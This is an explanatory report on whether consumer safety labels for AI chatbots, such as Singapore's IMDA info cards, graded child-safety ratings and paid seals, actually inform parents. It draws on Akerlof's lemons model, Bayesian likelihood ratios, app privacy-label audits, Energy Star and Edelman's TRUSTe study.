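# Consumer Safety Labels for AI Products: When They Inform and When They Mislead

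## What a safety label is and when it carries information

A consumer safety label is a short public statement about how safe a product is, written for the people who buy and use it. Cigarette warnings and the hygiene grades in restaurant windows are examples. In 2026 the government of Singapore, university researchers and a child-safety group all proposed such labels for AI chatbots.

A parent choosing a chatbot for a thirteen-year-old can compare prices, read what each company has written about child safety, and try the chatbots for an evening. The parent will still learn little about model behaviour (what the system does in response to users) over the thousands of messages the child will send, some of them on subjects the parent would never think to try. Most families now face some version of this choice. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the AI-testing arm of the advocacy group Common Sense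 Media, reports that nine in ten tweens and teens use AI and that 37% have used it to discuss feelings or personal problems.

AI products differ greatly in how safe they are for children. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes KORA, a benchmark that covered models from nine companies that were current in early 2026. The average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios, and the best and worst OpenAI models stood 53 points apart, so even a familiar company name was a poor guide. Each model was also tested a second time after being told that it was talking to a child of a given age, and scores rose by 26 points on average. The same model can therefore be much safer or less safe depending on its set-up, which parents cannot see. The deployer, meaning the organisation that offers the application to the public, chooses that set-up, often for another company's model.

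Rare failures are even harder to detect. Developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, but deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A parent who holds 50 trial conversations has about one chance in 200 of seeing it. A tester who holds 1,000 has a little under one chance in ten. If a million children hold one conversation each, about a hundred of them get the dangerous answer.

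Outside testers can at least see more than a family can. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, its researchers open accounts as teenagers, play a range of teen personas and often repeat the same prompt, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. In October 2026, the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT missed over one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers judged necessary. OpenAI disputes that the testing reflects how its safeguards work in practice, but a family that tried the chatbot for an evening would have too little evidence to debate the point.

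### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Its example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

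In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. That car is worth 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of p, to a buyer, so buyers won't pay p. No car sells at any price, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

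This model fits chatbots only loosely, because many are free and have no price that could fall. The weak reward for quality still applies. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers and hardly at all to the one who supplied it. A company that spends a year reducing missed crisis referrals has no easy way to prove the improvement to parents, and a rival that did no such work can publish an equally reassuring web page.

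The chatbot buyer is worse off than the car buyer in two respects. Someone who drives a car for a year learns what it is like, but a parent who subscribes to a chatbot for a year learns little about it without reading the child's conversations. The seller's knowledge is also incomplete, because the gap in scale between testing and use that Jones and colleagues describe applies to the company's tests.

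Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains, licences and certificates as institutions that arise to help buyers who can't judge quality for themselves. A safety label is a kind of certificate. Someone with the means to examine the product closely summarises the findings in a form that a parent can understand in seconds. The label is less reliable if the examiner was careless or is the seller.

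### Four forms of label, and one thing that is not a safety label

The simplest safety label is the *seal*, a pass-or-fail mark for a product or company, such as the TRUSTe privacy seal for websites that Edelman (2009) studied in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. A certifier decides who may carry the seal. A *graded label* places the product on a scale. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute rates products on five levels, from Minimal to Unacceptable Risk, and gave ChatGPT for Teens the worst rating. The MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents another graded label, the AI Nutrition Label, which summarises the strengths and weaknesses of ten models.

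An *information card* is a structured page of plain-language disclosures written by the deployer, like the chatbot info card in the *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, Singapore's media regulator. The card is self-declared unless someone outside the company checks it before publication. A *warning label* is a notice, shown before or during use, that names a harm the product may cause. The reminders in ChatGPT for Teens that ChatGPT is an AI tool are similar, but they don't mention a harm.

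People also use the term "AI labels" for notices that AI made something or that the user is talking to an AI, but these are not safety labels. The European Union's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from August 2026, and requires that users know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The European Commission has also produced official icons for AI-generated content, as eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026) describes. These notices show that AI is involved, not whether the content or product is safe. The same icon can appear on a fraudulent video of a politician and on a harmless cartoon, and a chatbot labeled as an AI on every screen can still respond badly to a suicidal teenager.

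### When a label is evidence of safety

A label informs a parent only if seeing it should change the parent's estimate of how likely the product is to be safe. Whether it should depends on what "safe" means. For example, a product might count as safe if it recognises at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis, the minimum the Youth AI Safety Institute currently sets. A different behaviour or threshold would change which products count as safe.

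Edelman derived the condition for website seals, and the reasoning holds for any label. Write P(safe) for the share of all products that are safe, and P(label | safe) for the share of safe products that carry the label. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

P(safe | label) = P(label | safe) × P(safe) / P(label)

The label raises the estimate when P(safe | label) is greater than P(safe). From the formula, that happens exactly when P(label | safe) is greater than P(label), the share of all products that carry the label. But P(label) is a weighted average of two rates, the rate among safe products and the rate among unsafe ones. The safe rate can exceed that average only if it exceeds the unsafe rate:

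P(label | safe) > P(label | unsafe)

A label is evidence of safety only if a larger share of safe products than unsafe ones carry it. Dividing the share of safe products that carry the label by the share of unsafe products that do gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. The odds that a product is safe after seeing the label equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The label is evidence of safety if the ratio is above 1, no evidence if it is 1, and evidence of danger if it is below 1.

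In a hypothetical market of 100 chatbots, 80 are safe, so a parent who picks one at random has an 80% chance of getting a safe one, or odds of 4 to 1. A strict certifier gives its seal to 60 of the 80 safe chatbots and 1 of the 20 unsafe ones. Since 75% of safe chatbots and 5% of unsafe ones get the seal, the likelihood ratio is 15, and the odds that a chatbot with the seal is safe rise to 60 to 1. A lax certifier checks little and approves 90% of both the safe and the unsafe chatbots, so its seal leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

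| Certifier | Safe products with the seal (of 80) | Unsafe products with the seal (of 20) | Likelihood ratio | Safe share among products with the seal | Safe share among products without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 1 | 15 | 98% | 51% |
| Lax | 72 | 18 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Lax, with unsafe sellers keener to apply | 36 | 18 | 0.5 | 67% | 96% |

The lax certifier could truthfully advertise that 80% of the products it approves are safe, but a parent who ignored the seal and chose at random would have the same 80% chance of picking a safe product.

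The last row adds adverse selection, in which worse sellers are more likely to seek a label when it is easy to get and buyers trust it. Half of the safe companies now do not apply because they see no need for the seal, while all 20 unsafe ones still apply because they want the reassurance it gives buyers. The certifier keeps the same standards as in the other lax case and again approves nine in ten applicants of each kind. Because the mix of applicants has changed, a parent would now do better to avoid companies with the seal.

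A notice that the law requires on every chatbot cannot help anyone choose among chatbots, because safe and unsafe products all carry it. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1. A universal warning does not help with that choice either, but it may still change how someone uses a product they already have.

The result depends on how many unsafe products are on the market as well as on the likelihood ratio. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around this. In it, 330 people each made 30 decisions, judging skin images for cancer, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could hand each decision over to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. The researchers gave a high score to every good system and to a third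 of the lemons, to represent systems that do well in tests but badly in use.

The likelihood ratio was 3 throughout, meaning that a good system was three times as likely as a lemon to score high. With three lemons in the pool of ten, a high-scoring system was good seven times in eight. With six lemons, it was good two times in three. With nine, it was good only one time in four, and a participant who understood this would have done better to decide alone. A parent who sees a seal on a chatbot is in much the same position, but knows neither the likelihood ratio nor the share of lemons.

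### Three tests for a label

A label helps the parent only if it tracks behaviour, people read it correctly, and they decide better with it than without it. To check whether the label tracks behaviour, researchers need independent tests of labelled and unlabelled products, which yield the likelihood ratio. To check whether people read it correctly, researchers can ask them what they think it covers and compare the answers with what it does cover. The cleanest way to check whether it improves decisions is to show it to some people and not to others, as Erlei and colleagues did, and compare what they choose.

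A label can pass one of these tests and fail another. This probably happens most often when a label is true but readers take it to cover more than it does. According to OpenAI's help pages, the Study Hours feature in ChatGPT for Teens lets a teenager or a linked parent choose when eligible new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints and guidance instead of answers. That description is literally accurate, but the teenager can leave Study mode during those hours by deleting a short prefix from the message. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios this was deliberate, and that the company had consulted education experts and teenagers before designing the feature as a flexible setting rather than a parental lock.

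The sentence about Study Hours would pass a fact-check if it appeared on an information card, but a parent could easily read "parent-set Study Hours" as a lock. The Youth AI Safety Institute treats the easy exit from Study Hours as a failure of the control and worries more generally about false confidence among parents, though its evidence comes from testing the product, not from asking parents what they understood. Edelman describes the same gap for TRUSTe, whose rules did not restrict junk email or advertising software, while users seemed to take the seal as a general sign of good business practice.

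A parent may also correctly understand that a seal means "this certifier approved this product" and still learn little from it, because the certifier approves almost every applicant.

People may not make the best decision even when a label tracks quality and they read it correctly. Erlei and colleagues gave one group of 30 participants enough information to identify a good AI system with certainty. The participants almost never chose a bad one, so they evidently understood the information. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to the system and made the rest themselves, earning roughly a fifth less than they could have. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

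The imperfect accuracy score helped people when lemons were less common. When three of the ten systems were lemons, people who saw the score got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than people who saw no label. When six were lemons, they got about 0.8 more right. In these two cases, they picked better systems but did not use AI more often. When nine were lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

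## Labels that the seller writes

Erlei and colleagues provided the accuracy scores in their experiment. On the open market, somebody has to write the label, and the company that offers the product can usually do it fastest and most cheaply. Singapore adopted this approach on 20 July 2026, when IMDA issued voluntary guidelines asking chatbot deployers to write an information card about their own products.

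### What goes on Singapore's card

IMDA interviewed local chatbot users and built the card around four questions: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to the user's data, and how to report a problem. The card can be a web page, a document or a pop-up. To meet the minimum, a deployer needs one "substantive disclosure" under each question. This must be a concrete, specific statement that users can act on, so "We take safety seriously" does not qualify. The deployer should also show a short safety statement with a link to the card when someone first opens the chatbot, and keep the card easy to find after that.

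Beyond this minimum, deployers decide what to disclose and how much. For each of several common risks, IMDA suggests that deployers describe the harm, the safeguards against it, how they know the safeguards work, and what precautions users should take. For a chatbot open to under-18s, this might cover age checks, session limits and parental controls. But deployers may describe effectiveness in words, through an account of their testing or an assurance statement, and need not publish scores. If one chatbot missed one in a hundred messages disclosing a crisis and another missed one in four, both companies could still truthfully write that they test crisis responses before every release.

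A deployer that builds on another company's model need only disclose what is reasonably available to it, for example from the provider's public documentation or its contract. IMDA does not expect the deployer to vouch for the provider's internal safety tests. That is fair to a bank or an airline, which cannot inspect those tests. But the card can therefore omit information about the model itself, although Herlin's 53-point gap between two OpenAI models suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

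IMDA's example of a substantive safety disclosure is that the chatbot can make factual errors, so users should verify its answers before relying on them for important decisions. The advice is sensible and users can act on it, but the disclosure is true of every chatbot, so it can't help them choose one. A deployer could still meet the minimum by answering the safety question with that sentence alone.

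*AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared the card to a medicine label, which leaves out most of the science but covers what the drug is for, how to take it and which side effects to watch for. The comparison fits the card's style but not its reliability. A drug regulator reviews a medicine's label and the trial data behind it before the medicine goes on sale. Under Singapore's guidelines, nobody outside the company has to see a chatbot card before publication, or the tests behind it.

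### Why it is voluntary, and who has published a card

IMDA believes that much of what users need to know is already public, but that companies scatter it across terms of service, privacy policies and blog posts, in language that is too technical or too promotional. It argues that deployers know their own applications and users best, and that risks may vary too widely for universal safety thresholds to be practical. Companies should at least state their own safety commitments, so that the public can judge them against those commitments. IMDA also hopes that a common layout will let users compare chatbots. Letting deployers choose what to disclose makes this harder, because a comparison requires the same fact about each product.

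In May 2026, Teo said that Singapore might start with a voluntary framework and see how effective the labels were before deciding on the next step, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding 'nutrition labels'*. She also said the country was developing testing frameworks and accrediting organisations to evaluate AI products. These evaluations could one day provide the outside check that the card lacks.

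Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, has pressed the government twice on whether disclosure is enough. In May she asked whether it would also mandate safeguards such as age assurance and safe default settings. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, replied that the labels would complement separate baseline standards for online safety, such as the age checks required of app stores since April. In September she asked whether the government would make disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare or children. MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and said it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. Neither answer included a date for a decision or a measure for judging whether the labels are effective.

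Reports differ on what companies have agreed to do. Lee, the Straits Times reporter, wrote that Google, Meta, DBS Bank, OCBC Bank, Singapore Airlines and the health-technology agency Synapxe would roll out their own cards over the next 12 months. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), citing IMDA, says only that the companies intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over that period. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'*, also credited to Xinhua, gives the period as six to 12 months. The weaker version fits better with the companies' own statements. In IMDA's *Annex*, which collects launch statements from all of them except Synapxe, each company welcomes the guidelines or praises transparency in general, but none promises to publish a card.

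As of early December 2026, cards that companies have published under the guidelines are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is a one-page government notice, SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, for a chatbot that helps residents find public support schemes. The notice is undated and does not use the term "info card", so it may not be an attempt to follow the guidelines, but it is still a fair example of what a well-meaning deployer writes.

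| Question on IMDA's card | What the Chat.Gov.SG notice contains |
|---|---|
| What can the chatbot be used for? | Finding and explaining government schemes, but not assessing eligibility, submitting applications or giving exact translations |
| How reliable and safe is it? | Answers are AI-written summaries of official sources, and users should confirm eligibility with the agency; no safeguards or test results |
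| How is user data handled? | Users should not share personal or sensitive information; nothing on what the service collects, keeps or uses for training |
| How can users report issues? | A contact link; nothing on what happens to a report |

The first answer is excellent because a resident who reads it will know not to treat the chatbot's reply as a decision on a benefit. The data answer falls short of IMDA's minimum, and users may find its advice hard to follow. The notice opens by inviting users to ask about their "unique needs and situation", and someone looking for help after a divorce or a cancer diagnosis can hardly do that without sharing something sensitive.

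HealthHub, Singapore's public health portal, is an example of the scattered information that IMDA wants to end. In a version that predates the guidelines, HealthHub spread information about its chatbot over seven help articles. In the article on personal data, it tells users that their conversations "remain anonymous" and separate from their health records. In the next paragraph, it says it may collect their interactions, including any personal information they choose to share. Both statements can be true, but a reader who stops at the first will get the wrong idea.

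### How accurate are app privacy labels?

App stores have a longer record of self-declared software labels. Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for new and updated apps since December 2020, and Google has required them to fill in a similar Data safety section for Android apps since July 2022. On Apple's page for the Gemini app, for instance, a line stating that Google "indicated" these practices appears above a list of data types that includes location, contacts and search history. These labels are a useful test case because researchers can run an app, record the data it sends and compare that data with the label.

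In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps, about 22% of which carried the label "Data Not Collected". Of those, 80% contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code that collects data about users, and 69% contacted a known tracking company's domain as soon as the researchers opened the app. Contacting such a domain does not always break Apple's rules, which exempt some data from disclosure, but a user who believed the label would usually have been wrong.

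The label still gave shoppers some information. Among apps whose developers admitted to collecting data, an even higher share, 92%, contacted a tracking domain at first launch. These figures imply that about half of the apps that contacted no such domain carried the "Data Not Collected" label, compared with 18% of the apps that did contact one, a likelihood ratio of about 3. A shopper could therefore have used the label to pick apps that were less likely to track, although most apps with the label still tracked.

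*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at label errors in a study of 5,102 iPhone apps. The study is named after its tool, which runs an app, intercepts its network traffic, and uses the destination and the code that sent the data to infer the purpose. The tool then compares the data and the purpose with the label. Some developers had left out a type of data altogether. Others had disclosed the data but given a wrong purpose, such as "app functionality" for data that went to advertisers, or had listed only some of the purposes. Leaving out a type of data was the most common fault, and affected more than half of the apps.

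The evidence on Google's labels is no better. *See No Evil* (Mozilla Foundation, 2023) compared the labels of the 20 most popular free apps and the 20 most popular paid apps in Google's store with the companies' privacy policies, and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. It gave 16 apps, including Facebook and Twitter, its lowest grade. Google objected that a privacy policy often covers a company's whole range of products, while a label covers a single app, so the two need not match. The objection is reasonable, because Mozilla did not observe what the apps did.

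In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) ran almost 5,000 Android apps automatically and recorded the data that left the phone. They concluded that 81% of the apps misrepresented their data collection or sharing, which is close to Mozilla's figure despite the quite different method.

Honest developers can make most of these errors. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in the label for apps they had built. The developers misread Apple's definitions of terms such as "tracking", and often did not know what data the third-party code in their apps collected. Some reported too little and others too much. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found the same mix across 1.1 million Android apps. Over-reporting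 is hard to explain as deceit, since it makes an app look worse than it is.

Besides third-party code, an app's own core code can cause discrepancies, as Arkalakis and colleagues found in 41% of cases. They also found gaps and ambiguities in Google's instructions that made it easy to give incomplete answers. Some developers may also fill in the form carelessly. Balash and colleagues followed more than 1.6 million iPhone apps until October 2022 and found that 42% of those with labels declared no data collection. They suspected that many developers chose that answer because Apple required them to choose something.

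Chatbot deployers are in much the same position as these developers, since most build on a large component that another company made and that they can't inspect. IMDA's exemption means they don't have to guess about it, which should prevent some false statements but leaves a gap. Their task is also harder in one way, because how well a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager is a matter of frequency and judgement, while a developer can, with effort, find out whether an app sends location data to an advertiser. A company could therefore overestimate its own chatbot in good faith.

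### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

App stores employ reviewers, but until 2010 Energy Star, the US government's seal for energy-efficient products, accepted manufacturers' own energy data unchecked for most kinds of product. The US Government Accountability Office (2010), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the programme in *Energy Star Program*. Its investigators invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products over nine months. Energy Star approved 15 of them, rejected two and never replied about the other three.

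One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a "room air cleaner", which the investigators illustrated with a picture of a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Real companies saw two of the invented manufacturers on Energy Star's list of partners and contacted them to ask about buying their products. The programme rejected two products, both in cases where it required verification by an independent firm that it chose. For another product, it asked for proof of compliance with a safety standard on ozone emissions, and accepted the investigators' own certification.

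This test showed what a dishonest manufacturer could get away with, but not how many real manufacturers were lying. A few months earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had bought and tested 60 Energy Star products. All but one met the programme's standards, and many exceeded them. Manufacturers had some reason to be honest, since a rival with a power meter could expose them.

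The inspector general's tests also showed that some products without the seal performed as well as those with it, or better. Nearly every labelled product was efficient, but that alone did not make the seal strong evidence of efficiency. The same was true of the lax certifier's seal in the previous section.

The government changed the rules within a year of the covert test. From January 2011, before a product could carry the seal, its manufacturer had to have it tested in a laboratory recognised by the Environmental Protection Agency, and an independent certification body had to review the results. Certification bodies also had to retest at least a tenth of the qualified models each year, many of them bought off the shelf. The seal looked the same to shoppers, although the evidence behind it had changed a great deal.

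### CE marking and the AI Act

The letters CE on a toy or a phone charger are the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the European Union's legal requirements. The manufacturer works out which laws apply, carries out or commissions the tests, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and prints the letters. For most everyday products, no outside body takes part. Riskier products, such as many medical devices, must be assessed by a "notified body", an organisation authorised by a national government. Its four-digit number then appears beside the mark. National authorities can demand the file and take a product off the market, but they usually act after it has gone on sale.

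The AI Act extends this system to AI that it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark, which can be digital. A notified body must assess some biometric systems, mainly where the provider has not fully followed official European standards. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

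An ordinary chatbot or AI companion is not in any of the high-risk categories, so it will not carry a CE mark even then. A talking toy with a chatbot inside already carries one under the EU's rules for toys and radio equipment. Those rules cover hazards such as choking, toxic materials and electrical faults, so a parent cannot learn from the mark what the toy might say to a child. The mark was designed mainly for regulators and traders, who need to know that a product may be sold throughout the single market.

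### Reading a seller's silence

All of these schemes depend on what sellers choose to reveal. Economists have argued that this need not matter much, because buyers can draw conclusions from what a seller leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions every seller except the worst will disclose voluntarily, a result known as unravelling.

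Suppose five chatbots respond well to 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of messages in a crisis test. Each company knows its own score and can either publish it truthfully or keep quiet. If all five keep quiet, a parent can only assume the average, 70%. The companies with 90% and 80% look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent companies is now 60%, which gives the company with 70% a reason to publish. The average then falls to 55%, and the company with 60% publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent, and the parent can infer its score from its silence, so all five scores become known without a law requiring disclosure.

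The argument holds only if publishing a score is cheap, false scores are impossible or too risky, companies report on a scale that buyers understand, and buyers know that each company has a score to report. Singapore's card is fairly cheap to publish, but it lacks a common scale because a deployer can describe effectiveness in its own words.

The last condition matters because unravelling stops partway if some sellers have nothing to disclose and buyers cannot tell which ones they are. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed this. Suppose that five more companies have never run the crisis test, and that their chatbots average 70%, the same as the first five. If the companies with 60% and 50% also stay silent, the average quality of the seven silent chatbots is about 66%, so both gain from keeping quiet. The company with 70% still prefers to publish. IMDA's exemption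 for the model provider's tests lets deployers hide bad results in the same way, because a blank on the card may also mean that the deployer never saw any results.

Even when the conditions hold, buyers have to do the reasoning. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a two-player laboratory game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or report nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so a receiver who got no report should have guessed 1.

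Senders reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers did not allow enough for this, so they guessed too high on average when they got no report. Senders predicted these guesses quite accurately, so withholding low numbers was a sensible strategy. Receivers became more sceptical when they played many rounds and learned the true number after each one. Parents rarely get such feedback, and a parent who overlooks a blank on a chatbot's card may never find out what the company left off it.

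Something similar happens in real markets. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, estimated that these films earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than their quality would predict, so audiences evidently did not treat the missing reviews as a warning. US food labels before the mid-1990s, when nutrition labels became compulsory, are a closer parallel to Singapore's card. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets. All the low-fat dressings already carried a voluntary nutrition label but most of the fattier ones did not, so disclosure had started to unravel and then stopped. Once the law required labels, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that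 shoppers had not fully understood what the missing labels meant.

### What self-declaration does well

A seller's own label can still be useful, and for some purposes it is the only kind that could be ready in time. IMDA wants a card to be online by the time the public can use a chatbot, even in a trial version, so that a parent can read it before a child signs up. A company can do that because it knows its product and its launch date. An outside laboratory would need access to the product, charge a fee and have a queue, and it might finish after the company had switched to a new model. The company can also correct its own card on the day of the switch, if it chooses to.

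Cost matters most for small deployers. A retailer's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries poses little danger, and if the retailer had to buy an independent safety evaluation, it might drop the chatbot or ignore the scheme. A self-declared card takes perhaps a few days of staff time. Much of what the card covers does not need an outside check. The company is the obvious source for instructions on deleting a conversation or sending a complaint, and users can quickly find out whether those instructions are right.

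The card also puts a company's claims on record, so a regulator can hold the company to them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published promises, even if no law required them. In 2021 it settled a case against Flo Health, whose period-tracking app had more than 100 million users. The commission alleged that the company had promised to keep health data private while code in the app sent it to Facebook, Google and others. The settlement required Flo to get users' consent before sharing such data again and to undergo an independent review of its privacy practices. Singapore's guidelines create no new duties, but the country's Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act treats a false claim to a consumer as an unfair practice.

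Enforcement of this kind works only on statements specific enough to be false. If a deployer writes that its chatbot gives a crisis helpline number in at least 95% of conversations where a user mentions suicide, a tester can check the claim and a regulator can act on the result. But no test could disprove a statement that the chatbot can make mistakes. A company's lawyers will prefer the second statement, and IMDA's minimum allows it.

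## Seals that companies apply and pay for

A company can apply to an outside certifier for a seal. It pays a fee, answers questions about its product and, if the certifier approves, puts the seal on its website or packaging. Edelman found that websites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, even though outside review should make a seal more reliable than a self-declared label.

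### How a seal attracts the wrong applicants

Some buyers trust a seal, so a company that carries one wins customers it would otherwise lose. In a 2006 draft of the study, Edelman worked out when this makes a seal worth buying:

n × π × p × r > c

Here n is the number of people who visit the company's site in a year, π is the profit on a sale, p is the share of visitors who take the seal at face value, r is how much the seal raises the chance that such a visitor buys, and c is the yearly cost of the seal.

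Suppose two AI companion apps each get 200,000 visitors a year and earn $20 per subscription, and half of the visitors trust seals. One app is well known and well liked, so a seal would persuade only one in 2,000 of the trusting visitors to subscribe. That is 50 subscriptions, worth $1,000. The other app is obscure and has some alarming reviews, so a seal would persuade one in 200. That is 500 subscriptions, worth $10,000. If the seal costs $3,000, only the obscure app's company applies.

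A good new app also has a lot to gain from a seal, so obscurity alone would not fill a scheme with bad products. But a bad seller may earn more on each sale, because it charges full price for something that cost less to make. Edelman cites a study by Animesh and colleagues that fits this explanation. It found that lower-quality firms bid more for search advertisements when buyers could not judge the product in advance.

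A certifier's checks should keep such sellers out. The seal would no longer be worth the money to the obscure app if it had to spend $20,000 fixing its crisis responses before it could pass. But if the certifier only reads the answers on a form, the app can get a seal well worth buying for the same $3,000 a safe competitor would pay.

The certifier has little immediate reason to check applicants more carefully. It earns a fee when it approves an applicant, and often another at each renewal, but nothing when it refuses one. Stricter rules would also put off future applicants. Paying certifiers in other ways would change these incentives, but companies seeking the seals funded both schemes that Edelman studied.

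### Half a million websites

Edelman measured how websites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested them automatically. Its software gave a fresh email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded every program a site offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this. The study matched these results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most visited sites.

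| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The seal, which TRUSTe sold as a reassurance, was a mild warning sign. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites carried it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who knew this and saw the seal should have lowered the odds that a site was trustworthy from 39:1 to about 17:1. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy.

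Sites that buy seals differ from other sites in ways that could explain the gap, so Edelman ran regressions that controlled for each site's popularity and domain ending, such as .com or .org. TRUSTe's seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than simple static sites can. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated effect was smaller but still statistically significant. This control is crude because it counts both a shop that emails its customers weekly and a site with one contact form as complex.

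Edelman also expected the quality of TRUSTe's members to fall over time, and checked this against old membership lists. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The share was 1.77% in January 2000 and 3.41% in January 2006, when there were 1,554 members. These figures aren't comparable with the 5.4%, because they cover TRUSTe's whole list rather than only members among the most visited sites. Edelman also judged every site by its behaviour at the time of the study, assuming that a site's trustworthiness doesn't change. The zero in 1998 means little, since 28 ordinary sites would probably have included one bad site at most. The near-doubling after 2000 is better evidence of decline because it rests on larger numbers.

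A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine from the Better Business Bureau, was a better sign that a site was trustworthy. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The bureau also evaluated them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Their fees were similar, at up to $7,000 a year for BBBOnLine and $7,999 for TRUSTe. Of the sites with the BBBOnLine seal, 284 were trustworthy and 3 were not. Trustworthy sites were about 2.4 times as likely to carry the seal as untrustworthy ones.

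That result is fragile because it rests on three sites. A random group of 287 sites would have included about seven untrustworthy ones on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman also found no statistically significant effect in the regressions. Edelman writes that the good result also holds for complex sites, but the coefficient printed for them is negative, which would make the seal a bad sign there.

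BBBOnLine's privacy programme also stayed small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it closed to new applicants after Edelman had finished a draft of the study. The bureau also ran a reliability seal, which had about 50,000 members, and scrutinised each of them less. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy programme's members.

### TRUSTe's defence

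TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings in a blog post that September. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not whether the 12% were the dangerous applicants. As Edelman had pointed out, TRUSTe did not publish the changes it required, so outsiders could not tell whether sites had done more than reword their privacy policies.

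TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. Two had left the programme. A third, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was on the public list because of a database error. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software that sometimes appeared on people's computers without their consent. Webhancer kept its seal, but TRUSTe said the company would have to submit its software to a new certification programme. Removing all four from Edelman's count would leave 46 untrustworthy sites out of 920, or 5.0%, still twice the rate among sites without the seal. In a comment below the post, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. That supports Edelman's complaint that outsiders rather than TRUSTe were finding the violations.

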